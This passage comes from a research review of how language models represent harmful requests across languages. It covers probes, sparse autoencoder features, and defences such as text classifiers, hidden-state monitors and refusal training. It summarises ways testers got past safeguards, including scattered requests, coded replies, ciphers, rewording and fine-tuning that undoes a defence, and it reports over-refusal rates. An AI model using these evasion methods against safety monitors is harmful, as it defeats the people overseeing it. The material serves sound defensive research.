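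A second problem is that each harmful prompt in XSTest is closely related to one or two of the harmless ones. Balani and Panda used five-fold cross-validation for the English scores, training on four fifths of the prompts and testing on the rest. They don't mention keeping related prompts together. Splitting them between training and testing could raise or lower the score, since a test prompt would then have a nearly identical training prompt with the opposite label.

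The translated tests have a more serious weakness because Balani and Panda trained the probe on all the English prompts and tested it on translations of the same prompts. Qwen's hidden states have far more coordinates (3,584) than there are prompts (450), so a probe can memorise individual requests. If a model represents a French request much like its English original, the probe can recognise the request without having learned what harmful requests have in common.

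The high French score is therefore good evidence that the model represents the meaning of particular requests similarly in English and French, but weaker evidence that it has a general harm feature. The low Amharic score could also mean that the model no longer matches an Amharic request to its English original. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the probe on requests that were not in its training data in any language.

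Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, avoided this problem by training a separate probe for each of 18 languages and testing it on prompts it wasn't trained on. They used 385 AdvBench prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt of the same structure and similar length. AUROCs were at least 0.85 in the 13 better-resourced languages, including Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu they approached chance in late layers, and in Guaraní harmful and harmless prompts hardly separated.

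These results show where information about harm can be read for each language, but not whether the languages share a direction. Each probe could also have learned the words that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in its own language. Together, the two studies suggest that the information is present for Swahili but that an English probe recovers only part of it.

Li and colleagues tested probes on requests that mix languages, and the probes scored close to chance. Retraining them on ten languages did not help, as the average AUROC changed by only −0.006.

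### Where languages meet inside a model

Some of these disagreements may arise because probes read the hidden states at different layers. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer mixture-of-experts model built for English and major Indian languages. It sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, called experts.

A probe trained to identify which of six languages a prompt used was 99.6% accurate near the start of the model, 40% accurate at layer 11 and 96% accurate at the end. Guessing would be 17% accurate. Harm directions from different languages were also very similar at layer 11, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language.

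These directions came from 100 harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones, so differences in topic matter less than with Alpaca. But the requests in all six languages were translations of the same 100 pairs, so any other difference between the harmful and harmless requests would also have made the directions similar across languages.

The English direction was also longer, at 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages, so harmful and harmless requests were further apart in English. This fits the lower scores Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages.

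The harm directions were almost at right angles to the change in hidden states that accompanies a refusal, which was largest in the last layers. Their cosine similarities with it were at most 0.10. Adding the harm direction once, at layer 10, had no lasting effect because its influence on refusal words faded within about two layers. Adding it at every step of the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in Indian languages, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Harm recognition can therefore influence refusal even though the two have separate directions.

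The languages diverge again in later layers. Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. The overlap between English and the Indian languages, measured as the number of shared experts divided by the number in either set, fell from 0.43 at layer 11 to 0.03 at layer 18, no better than chance. A model could recognise harm in Tamil much as it does in English but still fail to refuse.

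In other models, too, the overlap between languages seems to be greatest in the middle layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports this pattern for safety-related features, but finds that safety signals are strongest in late layers. *LASA* (2026) bases a safety training method on a layer that represents meaning largely independently of language.

Balani and Panda chose the layer where the probe worked best in English, which in Qwen was ten layers later for hard negatives than for easy ones. The two tests therefore use different layers as well as different harmless prompts, which complicates the comparison. If the model's representations of different languages have started to diverge by the later layer, the choice of layer accounts for some of the loss, and a probe in the middle of the model might transfer better to Swahili or Telugu. They report no hard-negative scores for other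 layers in those languages.

### Disabling the parts that languages share

Similar directions don't prove that a model uses the same parts to handle harmful requests in different languages. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, tested whether one does by disabling individual neurons in the attention step. For each language, they found the neurons that mattered most for harmful requests and left out those that also mattered for ordinary ones. They then disabled the remaining neurons that a language shared with English.

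In Qwen3-8B, disabling the shared safety neurons raised the share of harmful requests in other languages that got harmful answers from 18.1% to 27.6%. Disabling the same number of random neurons raised it only to 18.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the shared neurons raised the share from 34.3% to 40.7%, while disabling random neurons made no real difference. Disabling all the safety neurons of each language had a larger effect, raising the share by 26 percentage points in Qwen and 37 in Llama, although Zhang and colleagues call the two effects comparable. The shared neurons therefore matter, but much of the mechanism may be specific to each language.

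*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects by disabling connected groups of neurons that span several layers. Disabling the groups that nine other languages shared with English raised the rate of harmful answers from 31% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Disabling random groups of the same size had almost no effect. But disabling all of a language's safety groups in Qwen raised the rate only to 83%, less than disabling the shared ones alone, so the size of the effect does not reliably measure how much the languages share.

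Both teams selected neurons using harmful requests paired with refusals, so they probably found neurons that help produce refusals. Their results are causal evidence that models use some of the same components to refuse in different languages, but they don't show that models share a representation of harm across those languages.

### Which languages support the claim

There is reasonably good evidence for an abstract harm feature in English, French, Spanish, Mandarin, Vietnamese and Arabic. In two model families, probes trained on English prompts work in the other five languages, even when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The similar harm directions in Sarvam-30B provide further support for Hindi. The main doubt is whether the probes would work as well on translated requests whose English originals were not in their training data.

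The evidence supports only partial transfer for Swahili and Telugu. It does not currently support transfer for Amharic, where high scores with easy negatives fall almost to chance with hard ones. Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní have even less support, because harm is hard to detect in these languages even with probes trained in the same language.

These groups describe models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and which group a language belongs to may depend on how well the model understands it. Belarusian has few speakers and little training text, but its refusal direction behaves much like the English one, perhaps because the language is close to Russian. A larger model that understands Amharic well might represent harm in Amharic much as it does in English.

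## Features found without harm labels

Researchers train a probe on prompts they have already labelled, so it can only detect the difference those labels define. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's hidden states without labels, and researchers then check whether any of those directions corresponds to harm.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

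A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from its dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, whether or not they meet the stricter definition that Barez and colleagues use. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, mainly used dictionaries of 16,384 features, of which at most 64 were active at a time. The network has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

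$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder gives every feature a score for the hidden state h, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The remaining scores, in z, show which features are active and how strongly. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its score and adds up the results to get ĥ, its reconstruction of h. The b terms are fixed offsets. In a common version, training minimises

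$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_F)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second penalises activity in the F features, so the network learns to use few of them at a time. Other versions keep only the k highest scores.

The penalty can keep the feature for a general concept inactive on texts about that concept. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for trees, with direction (1, 0), one for killing, (0, 1), and one for killing trees, (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the hidden state (3, 4) as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, for a total activity of 7, or as 5 times the third, for a total of 5. The penalty is smaller for the second option, so the general feature for killing stays inactive on a text about killing trees. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes this known problem, called feature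 absorption, using the example of a mathematics feature that is inactive on texts about algebra. A general harm feature could likewise be inactive on texts about a specific harm that has its own feature.

The features come without descriptions. Usually, a language model reads texts on which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. Another model then tests the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. Even a good description may not reveal which relevant texts fail to activate the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also note that earlier work obtained plausible descriptions for features in language models with random weights, so a plausible description is weak evidence that a model has learned a concept.

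Researchers still rely on human judgement about harm when they choose which features to study. They may select features by name, by effect on refusal, or by labels they apply after training the dictionary.

### General harm features in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found features for many kinds of harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This method is closely related to the sparse autoencoder, but it approximates the output of the model's MLP blocks instead of its hidden states, which helps researchers trace how features activate one another.

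One prompt asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the two together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. No single word in the prompt reveals the danger. According to the trace, features for the products activated features for the danger of mixing them. Those danger features then activated features for harmful requests, which activated features for refusing.

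Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suppressing groups of features:

| Suppressed features | Reply |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing the products | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | A public safety warning instead of an advertisement |
| Conversation between a user and an assistant | An immediate warning instead of the usual refusal |

Suppressing the harmful-request features stopped the model from refusing outright, but the model still used information about the danger. This supports the idea that those features connect information about a specific danger to refusal. The suppression set the features to negative values two or three times as large as their normal activity, which is a stronger intervention than switching them off.

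Connections between features across many texts showed a similar structure, with features for specific harms, such as assassination and blackmail, feeding into a general harmful-request feature. The specific features were mostly active in ordinary text, and the general ones mostly in chats where a user asked for something harmful. Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model learns many separate categories of harm from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning then combines them into general harmful-request features.

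This would explain why Llorente-Saguer's probes worked in base models, since a probe can combine many specific features even if the model has no general one. The direct evidence for when the general features form is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues observe that dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features, but such text contains few refusals, so a dictionary might leave those features out even if the model had them. A better test would compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

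Another case suggests that the general features respond to more than alarming words. Given a request that concealed a weapon's name, the model wrote out the name and began to answer before it refused. When it wrote the name, two features related to harmful requests or refusal reached only about 30% and 10% of their highest activity on the undisguised request. Lindsey and colleagues found that artificially activating a feature for making the weapon also activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon's name in general contexts raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. The harmful-request features therefore seem to depend more on what the user wants to do with the weapon than on the words in the request.

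These are selected examples from one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes. They also found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals across 200 varied harmful prompts. These features fell into loose groups by meaning, so even at the general level the model doesn't appear to rely on a single feature.

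*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) studied a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. The researchers wrote three prompts that the model answered but nearly refused, and found features tied to the subject of each one. For a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, they identified a feature for infectious disease that triggers refusal. The results show that specific features can lead to refusal, but three prompts are too few to show whether the model also has general ones.

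### How often a feature responds to similar texts

A feature named "harmful requests" would be of little use for detecting reworded requests if it were active on only some of them. Tian and colleagues call the share of similar texts that activate a feature its sensitivity. They measured it in four steps:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature.
2. Show them to a language model, without any description of the feature, and ask for 10 similar texts.
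3. Run the new texts through the model under study.
4. Compute the share that activates the feature.

The test covered 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Most scored well, including most of the 1,347 that were easy to interpret. But 82 of those 1,347 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges confirmed that the failures were genuine, rating 79% of a sample of texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

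Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These averages exclude features that were too rare or did not stay active on shortened versions of their own examples. Many features were excluded, including 79% of those sampled from the largest dictionaries. Features for harmful requests may well be among the rare ones, since ordinary web text contains few such requests.

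High sensitivity also doesn't prove that a feature is abstract. A feature for watermelons can score well if all the new texts contain the word "watermelon". In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing rewording by using paraphrases that keep a text's meaning. They trained dictionaries on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and separated common features, active at least half the time, from rare ones, active 0.5% to 5% of the time. In the widest dictionary, the common features stayed active on 95.6% of paraphrases and the rare ones on 58.5%. These averages exclude features active less than 0.5% of the time, so the result may not apply to the rarest ones.

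Some of these losses come from the dictionary rather than the model. Huang and colleagues used a dictionary that keeps only the k highest-scoring features, so a small change in wording can push a feature just below the cutoff while the hidden state stays almost the same. Among active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. So when a harm feature becomes inactive after a request is reworded, the model may still have the information.

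The two studies disagree about what lowers sensitivity. Huang and colleagues found that allowing more active features lowered the sensitivity of rare features, while dictionary size had almost no effect. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries and higher sensitivity when more features were active. The studies used different models and test texts, and much of their evidence comes from another kind of dictionary, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

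Looking at all active features together doesn't remove the problem. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added adjectives to nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and recorded which features were active on the noun. The active set changed in ways that did not match human judgements of how much the concept had changed. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the set should have kept the original features and gained some new ones. A detector that looks for a fixed set of harm features could therefore miss a harmful request because of an incidental detail.

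### Refusal and grammatical mood

A feature that strongly affects refusal may have nothing to do with harm. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) show this with grammatical mood, which distinguishes, for example, commands from questions. They rewrote 100 harmful and 100 similar-sounding harmless requests in several grammatical forms. In all 16 models they tested, refusal of harmful requests depended partly on grammatical form.

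The models' internal signal of harm was more stable. Klerings and colleagues trained probes only on commands and tested them on other requests in every grammatical form. Accuracy was about 70% for each form, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the grammar therefore hardly affected the probes, but they still misclassified about 30% of requests. Their success could also partly reflect vocabulary, since a request can keep most of its topic words when its grammar changes.

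To find out why refusal was less stable, Klerings and colleagues searched a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B for early-layer features that could strengthen the refusal signal and whose activity differed between grammatical forms. One had an automatically generated name that referred to imperative verbs, which are used for commands. When they amplified this feature, the model refused every harmful request not phrased as a command that it had previously answered. Random features amplified to the same strength had this effect only 18% of the time. Suppressing the feature in harmful commands stopped only a minority of refusals.

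The perfect score is less impressive because Klerings and colleagues chose an intervention strong enough to push the refusal signal past its usual level for refused requests. The comparison with random features is better evidence. Amplifying the feature also made the model refuse between 49% and 66% of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests it had previously answered. A control test on everyday requests showed no sign that commands alone trigger refusal. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a combination of apparent harm and grammatical form.

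Training data may explain the combination. In three open collections used to train chat models, commands made up 59% to 87% of the prompts, depending on the training stage. When Klerings and colleagues trained a model on safety examples in varied grammatical forms, most of the differences between forms disappeared. However, the model gave more harmful answers to direct commands than one trained only on harmful commands. The result also weakens the case for identifying harm features by their effect on refusal, because the same search can find a feature for sentence form.

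### Harm features in eight languages

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses dictionaries to examine harm features in English and seven other languages. For each language and layer, it selects the five features most informative about whether a model's reply was harmful. All the prompts were potentially harmful questions, so some of these features may distinguish questions the model will answer from those it will refuse, rather than harmful requests from harmless ones.

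The study also selected features that identify the language of a prompt and compared their directions with those of the harm features. In late layers, the average cosine similarity was 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B, and for Hindi in Qwen it reached 0.57. In Gemma-2-9B, the average was only about 0.1. The study attributes this difference to the models, but it used publicly released dictionaries for Gemma and trained its own for the other two, so the dictionaries may be partly responsible.

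Removing the Hindi harm features reduced harmful replies in all three models, but because the features overlapped with language, Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their replies in Hindi. Gemma largely kept to Hindi. In a separate test, the study removed features linked to harmless replies in Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama. The selected features therefore carried information about language as well as harm, at least in Qwen.

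English shared few harm features with the other languages. In late layers, the overlap between its top five features and those of any other language, measured as shared features divided by features in either set, was at most 0.13. The overlap between Arabic and Russian in Qwen was 0.52. English's low overlap seems to conflict with Kompella and Mahajan's finding that English and Indian languages have very similar harm directions in the middle layers of Sarvam-30B. But a mean-difference direction combines the effects of many features, so it could be similar in two languages even if their five most informative features differ. The studies also used different models, layers and labels.

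### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Two dictionaries for the same model may contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the dictionaries' random starting weights. Dictionaries with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down hidden states, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

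Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries and counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The features that almost never reappeared mostly responded to surface wording. Their automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings (pieces of words) 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the features that almost always reappeared.

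Stable features were more likely to describe broader groups of meanings, which is somewhat encouraging for a general harm feature. Even the unstable features together covered much the same region of the hidden-state space in each run, but each dictionary divided that region differently. Harm could also occupy a reproducible region, with one dictionary dividing it into fraud and violence and another into threats and instructions. Neither study examined harm features specifically.

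### One feature or a family of features

The evidence fits a set of related, specific harm features better than a single abstract one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of more general features appears to connect these specific features to refusal. This is consistent with the probing results of Park and colleagues, who found a shared harm component with extra components for some categories.

The number of features in the family is much less certain, because it depends on the dictionary as well as the model. The penalty on activity can favour specific features over general ones, and a larger dictionary has room for more specific features. A model could therefore have a general harm direction that its dictionary splits into many features.

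It is also unclear whether the general features in Claude stay active when a harmful request is reworded, because Lindsey and colleagues did not measure the features' sensitivity. Researchers could test the features as a group on reworded harmful requests and matched harmless ones, using several independently trained dictionaries. If the group stayed active on the harmful versions and inactive on the harmless ones, detecting harm would not require a single abstract feature.

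## Defences that act on meaning

A defence against harmful requests only has to stop harmful replies, however people word their requests, and allow other replies. It doesn't need to find a single abstract feature for harm. Developers use three kinds of defence, which fail in different ways because they work on different material.

| Defence | What it works on | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The words of the request, and often of the reply | Costs more to run, and may not understand a disguise that the protected model can read |
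| Monitor on hidden states | Numbers the protected model has already computed | Often flags dangerous subjects instead of harmful purposes, and needs retesting when the model changes |
| Changes to the model's own response | The model's weights, or its hidden states while it replies | Can make the model refuse too much or follow instructions less well |

### Text classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two text classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's reply. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, so it can produce new training data by changing the rules.

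*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this system. Testers scattered a request through harmless material, or had the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the request. The reply classifier could not decode such answers because its input did not include the request.

These disguises also made the model less useful to an attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of difficult science questions when they were undisguised, but only 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. This supports the argument that attackers have to keep their requests understandable. But the two disguises reduced accuracy by such different amounts that others may well reduce it less.

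Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request while the model is still writing. Testers looked for a method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method that worked on more than five of the questions counted as a serious weakness. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

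A text classifier is usually smaller than the model it protects, so it may fail to understand a request that the model can answer. A monitor on hidden states avoids this problem by using the protected model's own internal representation of the request. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested this with enciphered text in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. When Llama-3.1-8B could not read the ciphers, a probe's AUROC was about 0.60. After the model was fine-tuned to read them, the same probe reached up to 0.989 without retraining, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

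The ciphers removed nearly every familiar word from the input, so the probe must have used something the model computed by decoding it. This is good evidence that a probe's reading can survive an extreme change in surface form. But decoding a text recovers its topic as well as its purpose, and the test doesn't show which of them the probe detected.

### How many alarms are correct

Monitors on hidden states are cheap enough to run on every request, but even a low false alarm rate then produces many false alarms. At a 1% false alarm rate, Llorente-Saguer's probe caught 79.7% of harmful prompts. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At those rates, the probe would catch 797 harmful requests and flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

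$$\text{precision} = \frac{797}{797 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.07$$

Only about 7% of the alarms would be correct. If 100 of the million requests were harmful instead of 1,000, the figure would be below 1%. A service that blocked every flagged request would therefore mostly block legitimate users.

A second detector can remove most of these false alarms. Suppose it examines only the flagged requests and confirms 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That would leave 717 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 88% would be correct. But this depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. If both react to the same alarming words, the second detector will confirm many of the false alarms.

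### Why single tokens cause false alarms

A monitor that scores every token has to combine those scores into one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. People often give a model entire codebases, so the longest test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Averaging the scores dilutes a short harmful request in a long prompt. If 20 tokens score 10 each and the others score 0, the average over 900,000 tokens is about 0.0002. Using the highest score instead can cause false alarms. If one token in a million scores high by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

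Both problems appeared in tests by Kramár and colleagues, who trained these probes only on shorter prompts. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the text.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.1% | 43.4% |
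| Highest-scoring tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 14.1% | 20.7% |

The window probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It largely solved the problem of length, but it still missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten into other forms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text, missed about half as many but flagged twice as many harmless security questions. A probe with access to hidden states therefore won't necessarily recognise a reworded request better than a good text classifier.

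Anthropic's probes must also score a conversation before it is finished. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores by averaging each run of 16 tokens, but each training conversation has only one label, harmful or harmless. Suppose two conversations open with the same innocent question and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each position t a weight that depends on its smoothed score:

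$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{e^{\bar z_1/\tau} + e^{\bar z_2/\tau} + \dots + e^{\bar z_T/\tau}}$$

Here z̄ is the average score of the 16 tokens ending at a position, T is the number of positions, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. Positions that look harmless get very little weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

He and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, identify a drawback. A few high-scoring positions still dominate training, so the probe can learn to react to isolated technical terms that also occur in legitimate biology discussions. The training data already included many harmless scientific conversations, so they changed the training objective instead. Their probe averages the K highest window scores, with K set to 8:

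$$z = \frac{\bar z_{(1)} + \bar z_{(2)} + \dots + \bar z_{(K)}}{K}$$

The numbers in brackets rank the windows from highest to lowest. Suppose a harmless conversation has four separate windows with scores of 6, −2, −2 and −2, while a harmful one has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The harmless conversation looks worse if each is judged by its highest window. With K set to 2, the harmless conversation scores 2 and the harmful one scores 3.

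He and colleagues also penalise uneven window scores in harmless conversations, which discourages isolated peaks. They don't apply the penalty to harmful conversations, where the harmful parts may be far apart.

The formula requires less independent evidence than it appears to, because the windows overlap. A single token belongs to up to 16 of them and could raise all eight of the highest scores, though the penalty on uneven scores may reduce this effect. The formula applies only during training. In use, the probe keeps a running average of its window scores, which lets it respond before the reply is complete.

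He and colleagues report that, in the biology tests, the new objective improved the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate by 35.55% over strong streaming probes. The corresponding AUROC rose only from 0.974 to about 0.982, so a small change in AUROC again accompanied a large change in detection. On a version of AUROC that emphasises low false alarm rates, the new probe beat Anthropic's earlier design by 1.6 to 7.9 points in chemistry, but by only 0.3 to 1.1 points in general high-stakes conversations.

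On the same version of AUROC, with Llama-3.1-8B, the new probe did about as well as a fine-tuned text classifier in biology (82.2 against 82.4), better in chemistry (76.3 against 66.4) and worse in general conversations (66.5 against 74.0). The probe had 262,000 trainable parameters, and the classifier had about 90 million.

Requiring alarming evidence in several places still doesn't distinguish a scientist from an attacker in long expert conversations, because these can contain technical terms throughout.

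Another approach changes the training examples. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary, a method it calls contrastive intent probing. So far only the paper's pilot study supports the method. Someone also has to write and check pairs for each subject, and the pairs can still differ in wording, as Schwarz's did.

### Probes in commercial systems

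Both Google and Anthropic combine probes with language models that read the text. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. In their tests, the probe classified the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error rate than either detector alone. A combination that used Flash less often still had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

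Anthropic's system monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a linear probe that reads every layer. When the score passes a threshold, a text classifier examines the exchange, and the final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

During a trial on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal and needed about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone.

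The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the system's false alarm rate must be far below the 1% in the worked example. But the system covers only a narrow set of weapons. With a filter for every kind of harm, many more requests would be borderline, including some that people disagree about.

Combining the probe with a text classifier works partly because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat the safeguards, the scores of two text classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's. Combining the probe with a text classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well.

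On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. This is consistent with Schwarz's finding that probes block many legitimate requests about dangerous subjects. A text classifier that checks the requests the probe flags can correct some of these errors, but it can't catch harmful requests that the probe doesn't flag.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the combined system and found one serious weakness. They would have found about 3.7 at the older design's rate, so chance could explain part of the improvement. No method got all eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

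In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic reports wider use of monitors based on hidden states. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now support monitors in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough as a primary defence. Much of this work aims to detect misconduct by the model itself rather than by its users. The work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less text to monitor.

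### Changing the model's response

A monitor must stop or replace a harmful reply after detecting the danger. Training can instead make the model less likely to produce one.

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) presented an early method that used hidden states. They observed that four kinds of attack moved the hidden states of harmful requests in roughly the opposite direction to a refusal feature. Restoring the feature to its usual value made the attacks much less successful.

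Yu and colleagues therefore trained models to refuse harmful requests while this feature was missing. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the average score of harmless prompts along it, they replaced each hidden state h with

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r + c\,r$$

This gives a harmful request the same score along r as an average harmless one. The model then has to learn to refuse it using other information. The method made three models more resistant to several attacks and needed much less computation than searching for new attacks throughout training.

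The explanation for why the method works now looks too simple. Yu and colleagues say that attacks share a mechanism, which is to remove the refusal feature, but Chua and colleagues found that some successful rewordings left the refusal signal active and lowered the harm signal instead. The two studies may have measured different things. Yu and colleagues measured the refusal feature at the last token of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues mainly found harmfulness, so the feature Yu and colleagues call refusal may partly represent harm.

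Chua and colleagues designed HARC to strengthen both signals together. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last instruction token and the harm direction, and let p_ref be the corresponding similarity for refusal at the last template token. For a harmful request, training minimises

$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where m is the required minimum. If m is 0.4, p_harm is 0.5 and p_ref is 0.1, the harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.3. Training then raises the refusal signal. For harmless requests, a similar penalty discourages positive values of either signal.

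HARC applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, where the harm signal often returns. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to those of the original model. The table compares HARC with ordinary training on refusals and with RepBend, a method that changes hidden states more broadly. The attack figures are averages over four kinds of disguised request.

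| Model | Method | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 0.551 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
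| Qwen2.5-7B | RepBend | 1.9% | 100% | 0.462 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

RepBend stopped slightly more attacks than HARC, but only by refusing nearly everything in XSTest. HARC reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, with almost no loss of capability. However, XSTest mostly contains prompts that use alarming words innocently, so the result doesn't show how HARC treats legitimate requests about dangerous subjects.

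It is also unclear how much the link between harm and refusal contributes. HARC and ordinary refusal training used the same prompts, but only HARC had a term that kept its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. That term could explain part of HARC's advantage in usability, but not easily why HARC refused fewer harmless prompts than the original model. The penalty on both signals for harmless requests may explain that.

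HARC was much less effective when a disguise had hidden the harm from the model. For requests presented as programming tasks, it reduced the attack success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. The method strengthens an existing harm signal, so it helps little when that signal is nearly absent. In a test where attackers could retrain the model, about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo HARC.

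Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, change hidden states during a reply without retraining the model. Their method works in four steps:

1. Run a harmful request through the model, both on its own and inside a disguise that leaves its words unchanged.
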